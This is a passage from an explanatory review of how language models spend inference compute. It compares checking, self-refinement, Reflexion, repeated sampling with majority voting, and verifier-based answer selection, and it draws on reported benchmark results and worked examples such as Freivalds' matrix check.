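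Measurements on real models fit the linear bounds fairly well. Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on their three tasks, in sizes from 5 to 101, with 500 cases of each size. With reasoning off or set to the minimum, accuracy soon fell to the level of guessing as the problems grew. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 was almost always right, and its token use grew roughly linearly with problem size. Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on two of the tasks at size 101, far more than the bounds require, but its accuracy at comparing ones and zeros still fell to about 75 percent.

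They also turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to reason in exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. On the route task and the third task, finding numbers that add up to a multiple of a given number, 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy. With 200 words, the model was nearly perfect even at size 101.

Under a linear bound, the number of tokens a task requires grows in proportion to the length of the input. That number is often modest, but a check of fixed length can't be reliable for inputs of every length. Singhi and colleagues' main experiments limited each check to 2,048 tokens. A verifier that wrote one token for each digit it counted would reach that limit at 2,048 digits, although a higher limit would let it finish.

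### Finding an answer and checking one

The argument so far has assumed that checking takes as much work as solving. Sikka and Sikka go further, claiming that verification is often harder than the task. This cannot be true of a reliable solver on a task with one right answer, because the verifier can solve the task again and compare answers. Even when several routes tie for the shortest tour, the verifier can compute the shortest length and compare it with the length of the proposed route. Checking therefore takes at most about as much work as solving, and it can take far less.

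A puzzle might have 100 statements, each true or false, and 400 constraints such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to assign true and false to the statements. No known method quickly finds an assignment that satisfies all the constraints in every such puzzle. But checking a proposed assignment only requires looking up three values for each constraint, or 1,200 in all.

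The constraints do not depend on one another, so a network can check them all at the same time. A single pass can therefore check a solution despite the limit on depth, which probably prevents it from solving large puzzles of this kind. A discriminative verifier, which needs only one pass, could in principle judge answers that no single pass could find.

How hard it is to check a claim about a tour depends on the claim. Checking that a route visits all 20 cities and is under 3,000 kilometers long takes 20 additions and confirming that no city is missing. Checking that no route is shorter is harder because the claim is about every other route, and there is no known way to give a short proof of such claims in general. Sikka and Sikka's example is the second kind of claim.

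Some cases do have short proofs. A tour enters and leaves every city once, so its length is at least half the total of every city's two shortest connections. For four cities at the corners of a one-kilometer square, that minimum is four kilometers. The tour around the edge is that long, so no tour is shorter. If a solver supplied this argument with its answer, the verifier wouldn't have to compare tours.

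If P ≠ NP, this gap between finding and checking is real for some problems. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, according to Maier (2026) in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, but nobody had published a proof by late November 2026. That month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart that researchers had long considered a "warmup" for P ≠ NP, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

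### Checking a matrix product

Matrix multiplication, another of Sikka and Sikka's examples, has a check that is provably easier than the task. Rūsiņš Freivalds published it in 1977. To test whether a matrix C is the product of two n-by-n matrices A and B, we choose a random column r of n zeros and ones. We multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result to get A(Br), and separately multiply C by r. If A(Br) and Cr differ, C is wrong.

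The method avoids multiplying A by B. It multiplies a matrix by a single column three times. Each multiplication takes about n² steps, so checking with each random column takes about 3n² steps.

A small case can be worked by hand. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the solver makes a slip and gives the second row as (43, 51). There are four possible columns r:

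| r | B times r | A times that | C times r | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | accept |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | reject |

Two of the four columns reveal the error, so a random one misses it with probability 1/2.

Whatever the size of the matrices, at least half of the possible choices of r reveal an error in C. A correct product always passes. If C is wrong, it has a wrong entry in some column j. With the other digits of r fixed, changing digit j from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two results in that entry's row. The gap therefore cannot be zero for both settings, so at least one of them reveals the error.

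Repeating the check with new random columns makes it less likely to miss an error. The chance of a miss is at most 1/1,024 with ten columns and less than one in a million with twenty. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, checking with twenty columns takes about 60 million steps, while the schoolbook method of multiplying the matrices takes a billion multiplications.

The saving depends on the size of the matrices. For 100-by-100 matrices, checking with ten columns takes about 300,000 steps, compared with a million multiplications to multiply the matrices again. For 10-by-10 matrices, the check takes 3,000 steps, three times as many as multiplying them again. The guarantee also assumes that the digits are random and that the verifier's arithmetic is right, and a language model may meet neither condition.

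For large enough matrices, Freivalds' check takes fewer operations than any possible method of multiplying them, because its exponent is 2 and Maier reports a minimum of 9/4 for multiplication. Sikka and Sikka had argued that reliable verification would generally take at least as long as the task, but their own example, matrix multiplication, is an exception.

### What a finite budget rules out

A weaker form of their argument still holds. If every reliable way to check the answers to a task takes more computation than a checker's total budget for one problem, that checker can't be reliable on the task. This is true of both a language model that writes out its reasoning and an ordinary program.

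Adding checkers does little to change this. A stack of k checkers, each with a compute budget of B, has a total budget of at most kB. They can use all of it on one long check only if each continues the work of the one before. How much that helps depends on how fast the compute needed for the check grows with the size of the problem. If it grows with the square of the size, four checkers can handle problems twice as large. If it doubles with every added item, a thousand checkers can handle about ten more items than one checker can. If one checker could confirm a tour of 40 cities with the Held-Karp method, sixteen that divided the work perfectly could confirm a tour of 43.

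When the total budget is fixed, even this gain disappears, because every added layer takes its share from the others or from the solver.

But none of this applies when the task and the check both fit within the budget. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, completes 50 steps correctly in about 60 percent of attempts. The other 40 percent fail even though they have the same number of tokens available. When Brown and colleagues sampled repeatedly from a small Llama model, it produced a right answer to nearly every competition problem, given enough attempts. Some of those answers may be lucky guesses, but for many problems the model evidently had enough compute to succeed and still usually failed.

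A model can also fail by misusing a budget that is large enough for the task. With internal reasoning on, GPT-5.2 almost always determined correctly whether a string of up to 101 digits had more ones than zeros. When Tomlinson and colleagues turned internal reasoning off and told the model to count step by step in its visible answer, it often refused or jumped straight to a wrong total, even though it had ample budget to count 101 digits. A second copy of the model, asked to check the total, could catch the mistake by counting properly, or it could take the same shortcut and accept the wrong answer. The theorems about circuits and tokens don't determine which will happen, because both are possible within the same budget.

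## After a first answer, is it better to check it, try again or think longer?

Suppose a model has answered a question it is capable of getting right, but may have made an avoidable mistake. The rest of the compute budget could go to a critique and a rewrite, to more attempts and a vote, or to a longer first attempt. Two early papers made critique look very promising. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had a model criticise and rewrite its own output up to four times. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, such as writing dialogue and making code more readable, but by no more than 0.2 points on mathematics. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had a model write reflections on each failed attempt and use them when it tried again. It reported gains of 22 points on simulated household chores, 20 points on questions that combine facts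 from Wikipedia and 11 points on a Python programming test.

Later work contradicted much of this for reasoning tasks. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested four models that had to decide for themselves whether to change an answer. After two rounds of self-correction, every model scored lower on every benchmark it was given. GPT-4 fell from 95.5 to 89.0 percent on grade-school word problems, although it used five calls instead of one. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, compared majority voting with several more elaborate methods at the same budget, up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Voting usually matched or beat them, and Reflexion did worst of the three methods in the main comparison. But the study used only 100 questions per dataset and, as Mirzaei points out, reported no error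 margins, so chance could explain many of the differences.

### Seven methods against a vote

Mirzaei repeated the comparison with more questions and tested the results for statistical significance. He used three sizes of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. He tested every method on the same 300 questions, 150 from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. He compared each method with voting at the same number of generated tokens, counting those in critiques and reflections.

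The seven methods were:

- One attempt: the model writes a single solution.
- Plan first: the model writes a plan and then a single solution.
- Self-Refine: the model criticises and rewrites its solution three times.
- Reflexion: the model says whether its answer is correct. If it says no, it reflects and tries again, up to three times.
- Forced Reflexion: the model always reflects and tries again three times, whatever it thinks of its answer. This variant is Mirzaei's own.
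- Best-of-8: the model writes eight solutions and then picks the one it thinks most likely to be correct.
- Debate: three copies of the model read one another's solutions, revise their own and then vote.

The table gives each method's accuracy minus the accuracy of voting with the same compute, in percentage points. Mirzaei ran only four of the methods on the largest model.

| Method | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 |
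|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Plan first | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | – | – |
| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7 | −5.1 | −3.6 | −6.3 |
| Reflexion | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | – | – |
| Forced Reflexion | −5.0 | −9.0 | −5.3 | −4.2 | −5.5 | −10.1 |
| Best-of-8 | −7.7 | −8.1 | −4.9 | −14.1 | −2.6 | −2.4 |
| Debate | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | – | – |

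No method was reliably better than voting. Ten of the 36 differences from voting were statistically significant after a correction for testing several methods in each setting. In all ten, voting beat Self-Refine, forced Reflexion or best-of-8, the three methods in which the model always checks its own work. Those three did worse than voting in all 18 of their comparisons.

The consistent direction of the results is better evidence than any single figure, because the individual figures are rough. With 150 questions, the study could usually detect only differences of at least five or six points, and only two losses remain significant under a stricter correction across all 36 comparisons. The 18 comparisons are also not independent, because methods in the same setting share their questions and voting results.

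In Mirzaei's results, Self-Refine scored the same as one attempt in five of the six settings. On GSM8K, for example, the smallest model got 72.0 percent right with one attempt of 292 tokens, and the same after three rounds of revision, which brought the total to 1,784 tokens. In the sixth setting, Self-Refine scored 2.6 points lower. Revision therefore did little harm, but it used five or six times as many tokens without raising accuracy, whereas a vote with the same tokens would have raised it. Forced Reflexion did slightly worse, tying with one attempt in one setting and scoring up to four points lower in the other five.

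The published version of Reflexion looks much better in the table, at least for the smallest model, but only because that model never retried. The 1.5-billion-parameter model labelled its answer correct on all 300 questions, although about a quarter of its GSM8K answers and over half of its MATH-500 answers were wrong. Mirzaei therefore measured a single attempt followed by a short verdict. The GSM8K score of 74.0 percent was two points above that of one ordinary attempt. This difference can't be due to reflection, and it gives some idea of how much these scores vary by chance. The 3-billion-parameter model did retry, on 23 percent of GSM8K questions and 69 percent of MATH-500 questions, and with that model Reflexion scored slightly below voting.

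A different wording of the question might make the small model flag its own answers as doubtful more often. But the result is a reason for caution about any method that selects when to act, because a good score may mean that it hardly ever acted.

### Letting the model pick, or counting

Comparisons between whole methods are somewhat uncertain because the methods differ in several ways at once. Best-of-8, in which the model chooses from eight solutions, allows a cleaner test. Mirzaei took the same eight solutions and counted which answer occurred most often, so only the final step differed.

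| Model and benchmark | Model picks | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% |

Counting won every time, but for the 7-billion-parameter model the gap is small enough to be chance. Mirzaei's breakdown of the disagreements suggests that the gap narrowed mainly because larger models agreed with the majority more often, which gives little reason to expect them to overtake counting soon. On GSM8K, the smallest model's pick differed from the majority answer on 30 of 150 questions, and the largest model's on only eight. When the two disagreed and exactly one was right, the 7-billion-parameter model's pick was right in 20 percent of cases on GSM8K and 33 percent on MATH-500. It would have to be right in more than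 half of those cases to beat counting. These percentages come from very few questions, and a larger model or one trained as a verifier could still turn out differently.

The small model had trouble partly because it picked the first of the eight solutions about three-quarters of the time. Asking it to score each solution separately might have helped, but Mirzaei did not test that.

The model's own choice did better than voting in one of his checks. He limited each response to 1,024 tokens, and some MATH-500 solutions hit that limit before they reached an answer. For the largest model, every method produced a complete answer on 109 of the 150 questions. On those, best-of-8 beat voting at equal compute by 2.7 points, a statistically significant difference. Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer significant. The 109 questions are the easier ones, so these results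 don't replace those from the full set, but they show that the token limit accounts for some of the losses. Voting can still work when only some attempts finish, while a method that keeps revising one solution depends on that solution being complete.

### Fixes minus flips

Revision can change a model's accuracy only by fixing a wrong answer or by turning a right answer into a wrong one (a harmful flip). In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) show that the change in accuracy equals the share of questions with a fix minus the share with a harmful flip.

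Suppose a check corrected a quarter of a model's wrong answers and spoiled one in twenty of its right ones. If the model first got 60 of 100 questions right, the check would correct 10 answers and spoil 3, leaving 67 right. If the model first got 80 right, the check would correct 5 and spoil 4, leaving 81. If it first got 96 right, the check would correct 1 and spoil about 5, leaving about 92.

The check is equally good in all three cases. A better solver just leaves it fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to break. If p is the share of first answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that the check fixes and h the share of right answers that it flips, the change in accuracy is

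(1 − p) × f − p × h.

The check helps only if f/h is greater than p/(1 − p). In the example f/h is 5, so the check stops helping once the model gets five in six questions right.

At a fixed budget, checking is the better choice only if its fixes exceed its flips by more than the same tokens would have gained in another way. In Mirzaei's experiment, the 3-billion-parameter model got 84.4 percent of GSM8K questions right with a single sampled attempt and 88.1 percent with voting on the same token budget as Self-Refine. Starting from that single attempt, Self-Refine's fixes would have had to exceed its flips by 3.7 percentage points to match voting.

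The balance between answers fixed and answers broken can differ greatly between tasks. *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026) tested a second call in which a model running on local hardware reviewed its own answers. On GSM8K, the second call fixed five answers and broke one. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, it fixed four and broke 51, and accuracy fell from 95.1 to 66.5 percent. The second call nearly tripled the number of tokens. In another version, the model skipped the second call when it was confident in its first answer. This happened on 163 of the 164 HumanEval problems, and accuracy stayed at 95.1 percent.

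Some experiments that made self-correction look good compared each answer with the known correct one and stopped as soon as they matched, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 with and without this stopping rule on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. With the rule, accuracy rose from 75.8 to 89.7 percent. Even random guessing would raise the score this way, since each retry is another chance to pick the right option. Without the known answers to decide when to stop, one round of self-correction cut accuracy to 38.1 percent.

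The model had the same kind of help in Shinn and colleagues' experiments with Wikipedia questions. After each attempt, a program compared the model's answer with the correct one and told the model whether it was right. The results show that the model can use such a signal, but not whether it can do without one.

Huang and colleagues found a different flaw in one of the Self-Refine tasks, writing a text that uses all of 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not clearly say that every concept had to appear, but the critique step involved checking for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues added the requirement to the first prompt, a single attempt covered 81.8 percent of the concepts, more than the 67.0 percent that Madaan and colleagues had reported after revision. The original gain had therefore come largely from telling the model about the requirement. With the clearer prompt, self-correction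 lowered coverage to 75.1 percent.

### Why a second look finds so little

To fix wrong answers without breaking right ones, a model has to distinguish between them. In their 2024 study, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a one-word verdict on its own answers. On GSM8K, it accepted 99.2 percent of the right answers but rejected only 15.6 percent of the wrong ones. It rejected 46.1 percent of its wrong answers on competition mathematics, and only 2.9 percent on questions that combine facts from Wikipedia. Madaan and colleagues had already found that when ChatGPT criticised its own mathematics, its feedback was "everything looks good" in 94 percent of cases. A checker that approves nearly everything breaks few right answers and fixes few wrong ones, which fits the flat Self-Refine scores in Mirzaei's experiment.

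Models can also change their answers too often. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) measured how often newer models revise an answer when they reconsider it. In Codenames, a word-association game, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer in 98.7 percent of cases, far more often than the other models, so it was not singling out its mistakes either.

A model that recognizes an error may still get the next attempt wrong. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), a study of 29 open models, treats spotting a wrong answer and predicting a useful revision as separate tasks. It also requires any rule for deciding when to revise to do better than both keeping every first answer and revising every one. If the rule is compared only with keeping every first answer, it may get credit for an improvement that would also come from revising every answer.

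A model revising its answer is also at a disadvantage because it sees its earlier mistake. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) separates this effect from the value of feedback. Small programming models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, retried problems they had failed, either from scratch, with their failed program in view, or with both the program and a diagnosis of the error. Starting from scratch worked better than repairing the old program. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in debates, where answers became less varied from round to round. Independent attempts stay varied, so one of them may avoid a mistake that the others make.

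### A check or a longer first attempt

Besides voting, an alternative to checking is to give the model more tokens to work out its first answer. Dip and colleagues compared this with checking, using Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before it answers. They first limited each attempt to 4,096 tokens.

Their check requires the model to run at least two tests of its answer, such as substituting it back into the problem or solving the problem by another route. The model may change the answer only if a test fails. On 2,000 practice problems, this check corrected more wrong answers and changed fewer right answers to wrong ones than asking the model to find its first error and recompute from there.

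They also built SEVRA, a system that decides which answers to check. A small classifier looks at the problem and the attempt, including whether the attempt hit its token limit, and predicts whether a check would fix the answer. The results on the 500 MATH-500 problems were as follows, with both input and output tokens counted:

| Policy | Accuracy | Tokens per problem | Harmful flips |
|---|---|---|---|
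| Accept the first answer (limit 4,096) | 59.0% | 4,313 | – |
| Check every answer | 75.5% | 8,125 | 2.2% |
| Check selected answers | 76.3% | 7,104 | 1.0% |
| Longer first attempt (limit 8,192) | 76.0% | 5,124 | – |

Selective checking was clearly better than checking everything because it checked 48.2 percent of the answers and cut harmful flips by more than half, although the difference in accuracy could be chance. But a longer first attempt reached about the same accuracy with 28 percent fewer tokens than selective checking. The longer attempt has no earlier answer to flip, though it may still get some problems wrong that a shorter attempt would have got right.

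Voting was hardly an option at this budget, because a vote usually needs at least three attempts to improve on one. An attempt used about 4,300 tokens, so the tokens used for selective checking would not have been enough for even two.

The gain from checking came almost entirely from attempts that had run out of tokens, mainly because the check gave the model more tokens to finish its work. Of the 500 first attempts, 227 hit the limit. Only 27 of those gave a right answer before the check, and about 110 did after it. The other 273 attempts finished normally, and 268 of them were already right, which left only five mistakes to fix. After the check, 267 were right.

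A higher limit does that more directly. When Dip and colleagues raised the limit to 6,144 tokens, accuracy rose from 59.0 to 68.0 percent, and at 8,192 tokens it reached 76.0 percent. Doubling the limit increased token use by only 19 percent, because many attempts stop long before either limit. The system also made fewer extra calls to extract an answer from unfinished reasoning. Even at 8,192 tokens, 22.8 percent of attempts still hit the limit, so raising it further might have helped more.

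The same pattern appeared on GSM8K, where the model started at 93.4 percent. Checking every answer more than doubled the tokens but left accuracy unchanged, because it gained 14 right answers among the 38 attempts that had hit the limit (from 6 to 20) and lost 14 among the 1,281 that had finished (from 1,226 to 1,212). SEVRA checked only 3 percent of the answers and reached 94.5 percent without turning any right answer wrong. With the longer limit, the model also reached 94.5 percent, using slightly fewer tokens than it had under the original limit.

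On CommonsenseQA, few attempts run out of tokens, so there is little unfinished work to complete during a check. Checking every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5 to 72.3 percent, because it changed 5.9 percent of the answers from right to wrong and only about 1.8 percent from wrong to right. On a question about where a heifer's master lives, for example, the model first chose the right option, then rejected it when checking. A vote among five attempts raised accuracy to 78.4 percent but used about five times as much compute as a single attempt.

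These results come from one small model, and the first limit cut off nearly half of its attempts at competition problems. A higher limit would have left fewer unfinished answers for a check to fix. Dip and colleagues recommend choosing the length of the first attempt before adding any checks, and keeping selective checks for systems that need a record of the tests or must limit how often right answers are changed to wrong ones.

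Even when the longer attempt does better, checking may be part of the reason, because the model could have used some of the extra length to check its own steps.

### Where revision has come out ahead

Some comparisons with equal token budgets do favor revision. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) gave the model Qwen3-30B between 2,000 and 16,000 tokens per question on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Across these budgets, successive refinements scored 6.6 to 8.9 points higher than a vote among parallel attempts. This may be because dividing a small budget among several attempts leaves few tokens for each. That would fit the SEVRA results, but it explains less well why the advantage persisted at 16,000 tokens.

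*CoRefine* (2026) describes a system that uses the model's confidence to decide whether to keep refining an answer. On most benchmarks, it matched or beat a vote among 20 attempts while using between one-half and one-twelfth as many tokens. On problems from a hard student mathematics competition, it beat the vote by 11.7 points. Part of the token saving comes from stopping early on easy problems, which a vote can also do once its first few answers agree. Early stopping can't explain the 11.7-point lead, though, because both methods used nearly the same compute on those problems.

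In competitive programming, *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) found that refinement scored higher than parallel attempts at every token budget, at about 0.49 versus 0.45 with 160,000 tokens. Each round of refinement began with feedback from verifying the previous attempt, and the model had extra training to reason at great length. Running several lines of refinement in parallel gave the best results, since each line stopped improving after a while and different lines explored different solutions.

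By contrast, *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that independent attempts did better than successive ones on competition mathematics and coding, even for models that reason at length. It considers whether the vote itself or the longer texts explain the gap, and attributes much of it to models trying fewer new approaches when they see their earlier answers.

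Limits on text length again seem to matter. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) found that additional rounds of refinement help only with a larger context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. The gains were small for the tokens spent and appeared mainly in mid-ability models, which still made mistakes and had some ability to fix them. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), Reflexion gained more than the other correction methods from a doubled token limit, because it rewrites the whole solution and so had reached the original limit most often.

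Refinement can beat independent attempts with the same compute budget, but not reliably. The result depends on the task, how long each attempt can be and what feedback the model is given on its previous answer.

### From small models to large ones

Mirzaei's largest model has 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. Among the models he tested, greater size closed most of the gap between picking an answer and voting, but it did little for rewriting. Self-Refine trailed voting by 6.3 points on MATH-500 for both the smallest and the largest model. Self-correction also did poorly in the 2023 and 2024 experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the problem is not limited to small models.

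But a stronger model can change which method works better. Wang and colleagues tested Tree of Thoughts, in which a model proposes several next steps, judges them and continues only from the most promising. The task was the Game of 24, which involves combining four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-3.5 did much worse with this method than with voting, but GPT-4 did much better, even after accounting for the compute used. Accuracy fell steeply when they replaced the model's judgments with random choices, so the judging was useful.

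Equal-budget tests of revision on the strongest models of 2026 are scarce. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) comes closest to the frontier. In each of five runs, two OpenAI models answered a set of questions and then revised their answers. Average accuracy fell from 96.8 to 96.4 percent for GPT-5-mini and from 84.2 to 83.1 percent for GPT-5.2. The experiment did not match budgets, but stopping after the first answer would have used less compute and scored slightly higher. The drops are about the size of the variation between runs, so they are better evidence that revision didn't help than that it did harm. They also come from only one revision procedure and one set of questions.

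Revision may be poorly suited to mathematics. A problem usually has one right answer, so a critique can improve little once the model has found it. An essay or a piece of dialogue can get better in many small ways, and Madaan and colleagues reported their largest gains on such tasks. Voting doesn't work on these tasks, so the practical alternative to self-criticism, as Mirzaei notes, may be to pick one of several drafts at random, and self-criticism could well beat that.

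## Is it better to let the model pick an answer or to count votes?

When Mirzaei's small models picked the best of eight solutions, they did worse than voting, which takes the most common answer. But each model looked at all eight solutions at once. A verifier may choose better if it checks each solution separately several times and the system averages the verdicts. This checking takes compute, so a fair test has to give voting the same amount.

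Singhi and colleagues ran such a test over a wide range of budgets. Their generative verifier writes a check of one solution, then answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the solution is correct. The check's score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes". The system averages each solution's scores over all its checks and returns the solution with the highest average.

In each experiment, the same base model solved the problems and checked the solutions. Singhi and colleagues first gave two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, extra training as verifiers. GPT-4o wrote the training examples with access to the correct solutions, and the researchers kept only the examples that reached the right verdict. Two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning model QwQ-32B, were only prompted to verify.

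For the smaller models, the team tested different compute budgets by repeatedly doubling the number of solutions from 1 to 256 and the number of checks per solution from 1 to 32. They measured the accuracy of each combination and calculated its compute as S(1 + λV), so that they could compare voting and picking at any given budget.

### Voting wins first, picking later

At low budgets, voting did better for every model and benchmark. The verifier needed several times as much compute as voting to reach the same accuracy, and usually far more to pull ahead:

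| Model | Benchmark | Compute to match voting | Compute to beat voting | Gain over voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 8 times | 128 times | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME 2024 | 16 times | 256 times | almost double |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | MATH | 64 times | 512 times | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | 4 times | 64 times | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | GPQA-Diamond | – | 256 times | 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times | 2.5% |

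These gains were measured on few problems. The team used 128 from MATH and 64 from GPQA-Diamond, and each year's AIME has 30. A gain of 3.8 percent on MATH is therefore at most about five problems, and 2.5 percent on AIME 2025 is less than one. Which method did better is more firmly established than the size of the gains, because the order was the same for four models and for both mathematics and science.

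QwQ-32B needed the smallest multiples, but each of its solutions and checks could run to 32,768 tokens, 32 times the limit for a solution from the other models. Even 16 times the compute of a vote among such long solutions is therefore a very large budget.

### Why more votes stop helping

For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions. By then, the most common answer in the sample is nearly always the one the model is most likely to give, so more samples rarely change the result. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 20 percent of attempts, one wrong answer in 35 percent, and various other wrong answers in the rest. A vote among hundreds of attempts would almost never be right, even though a single attempt would be right 20 percent of the time.

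Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, had two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answer each of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond at least 64 times. A vote among 64 attempts was less likely to be right than a single attempt on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen and 65.7 percent for Llama.

Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama, because the gains on the other questions were larger. On one question, voting raised Qwen's chance of being right by 66 percentage points. These questions were very hard for both models, and Llama's single-attempt score was barely above guessing among four options. Voting would probably lower accuracy less often on problems that are easier for the model.

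A system that could detect when voting would do harm could skip it on those questions. With the best number of attempts for each question, Qwen would have scored 48.6 percent, although Bahuguna estimates that this is several points too high because he used the same samples to choose the number and to score it. But Bahuguna's rules for recognizing such questions captured almost none of that gain. One rule drew eight attempts, accepted the most common answer if at least three-quarters of them agreed, and otherwise held a vote among 64. Qwen scored 36.8 percent under this rule, about the same as always voting, with 37 percent fewer attempts.

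Bahuguna also tested whether the model's confidence could identify the right answer, measuring confidence by how much more probable the chosen option letter was than the next most probable one. Across the benchmark, right answers had very high confidence about 6 percentage points more often than wrong ones. But among Qwen's answers to the same question, confidence did not measurably differ between right and wrong ones. A picker has to choose among answers to the same question, so this measure would not have helped.

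A written check can add information that neither the votes nor this kind of confidence contains. Suppose one of 16 solutions is right, and each check approves a right solution 70 percent of the time and a wrong one 50 percent of the time. With one check per solution, the checks would approve seven or eight wrong solutions on average, so they would hardly help. With 32 checks per solution, the right solution would get about 22 approvals on average, and the wrong solution with the most approvals would get about 21. The right solution would come first more often than not, even though it has only one vote.

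This calculation assumes that the checks make independent errors. If the verifier falls for the same mistake every time, averaging doesn't help.

In most cases, Singhi and colleagues needed at least 32 checks per solution to get good results, which suggests that individual checks were noisy. Letting the verifier pick the answer helped most on hard problems, where a right answer is more likely to be in the minority. On the hardest level of MATH, the verifier's success rate was up to 30 percent higher than voting's, in relative terms.

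Better checks would make picking worthwhile at lower budgets. When Llama-3.1-8B checked solutions without the extra training, it needed up to 16 times as much compute to match the trained version's accuracy.

### Dividing a budget between solutions and checks

A system that picks an answer has to divide its compute between generating solutions and checking them. Singhi and colleagues looked for the most accurate combination at each budget and fitted a curve through the results. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39, where C is the total compute.

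If the budget grows tenfold, these formulas give 10^0.57, or about 3.7, times as many solutions and 10^0.39, or about 2.5, times as many checks of each. For example, if the best use of some budget is 16 solutions with 8 checks each, the best use of ten times that budget is about 60 solutions with 20 checks each. At λ = 2, the larger combination uses about nine times as much compute as the smaller one, rather than exactly ten times, because the two exponents come from separate fits.

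In the fitted curves for the other models, the number of solutions also grows faster with the budget than the number of checks. A tenfold increase in budget gives 5.6 times as many solutions and 2.1 times as many checks for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 4.9 and 2.7 times as many for Llama-3.3-70B. One likely reason is that extra checks bring diminishing returns, since it takes four times as many independent checks to halve the random error in an average score.

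These formulas describe the best way to divide a budget if the system picks an answer. They don't determine whether it should pick one or count votes. At budgets where voting still does better, the best number of checks is zero.

### Using scores to weight the votes

A system can consider both how many solutions agree, which best-of-N ignores, and how good each solution looks, which plain voting ignores. In a weighted vote, it adds up the verifier's scores for all solutions with the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

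Montgomery and colleagues tested weighted voting with their small discriminative verifier. They also tested pessimistic verification, which takes the average score for each answer and subtracts a penalty that is larger when fewer solutions support it. For an answer supported by n of the N solutions, the penalty is 0.5 × ln N / (n + 1).

An invented example shows how the methods can disagree. Suppose 32 solutions contain three different answers, and all solutions with the same answer get the same score:

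| Answer | Votes | Average score | Total score | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.30 | 6.0 | 0.22 |
| B | 11 | 0.70 | 7.7 | 0.56 |
| C | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

Voting returns A and best-of-N returns C, while the weighted vote and pessimistic verification both return B. The two combined methods can overrule a majority answer that has poor scores, but a single high score for another answer is not enough to overrule the majority.

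Montgomery and colleagues drew 32 solutions per problem from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and applied each method to them. The table gives the share of problems solved, in percent:

| Benchmark | One attempt | Voting | Best-of-N | Weighted vote | Pessimistic verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 67.0 | 83.4 | 79.1 | 85.6 | 85.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9 | 66.6 | 60.8 | 68.8 | 69.1 |
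| LiveBench Math | 62.1 | 67.0 | 64.1 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| GPQA | 56.9 | 63.5 | 63.9 | 65.0 | 65.6 |

Choosing an answer by verifier score alone (best-of-N) did worse than voting on all three mathematics benchmarks. A larger pool of solutions is more likely to include a right one, but also more likely to include a wrong one with a high score. Combining scores with votes beat voting alone on every benchmark, by 0.5 to 2.5 points.

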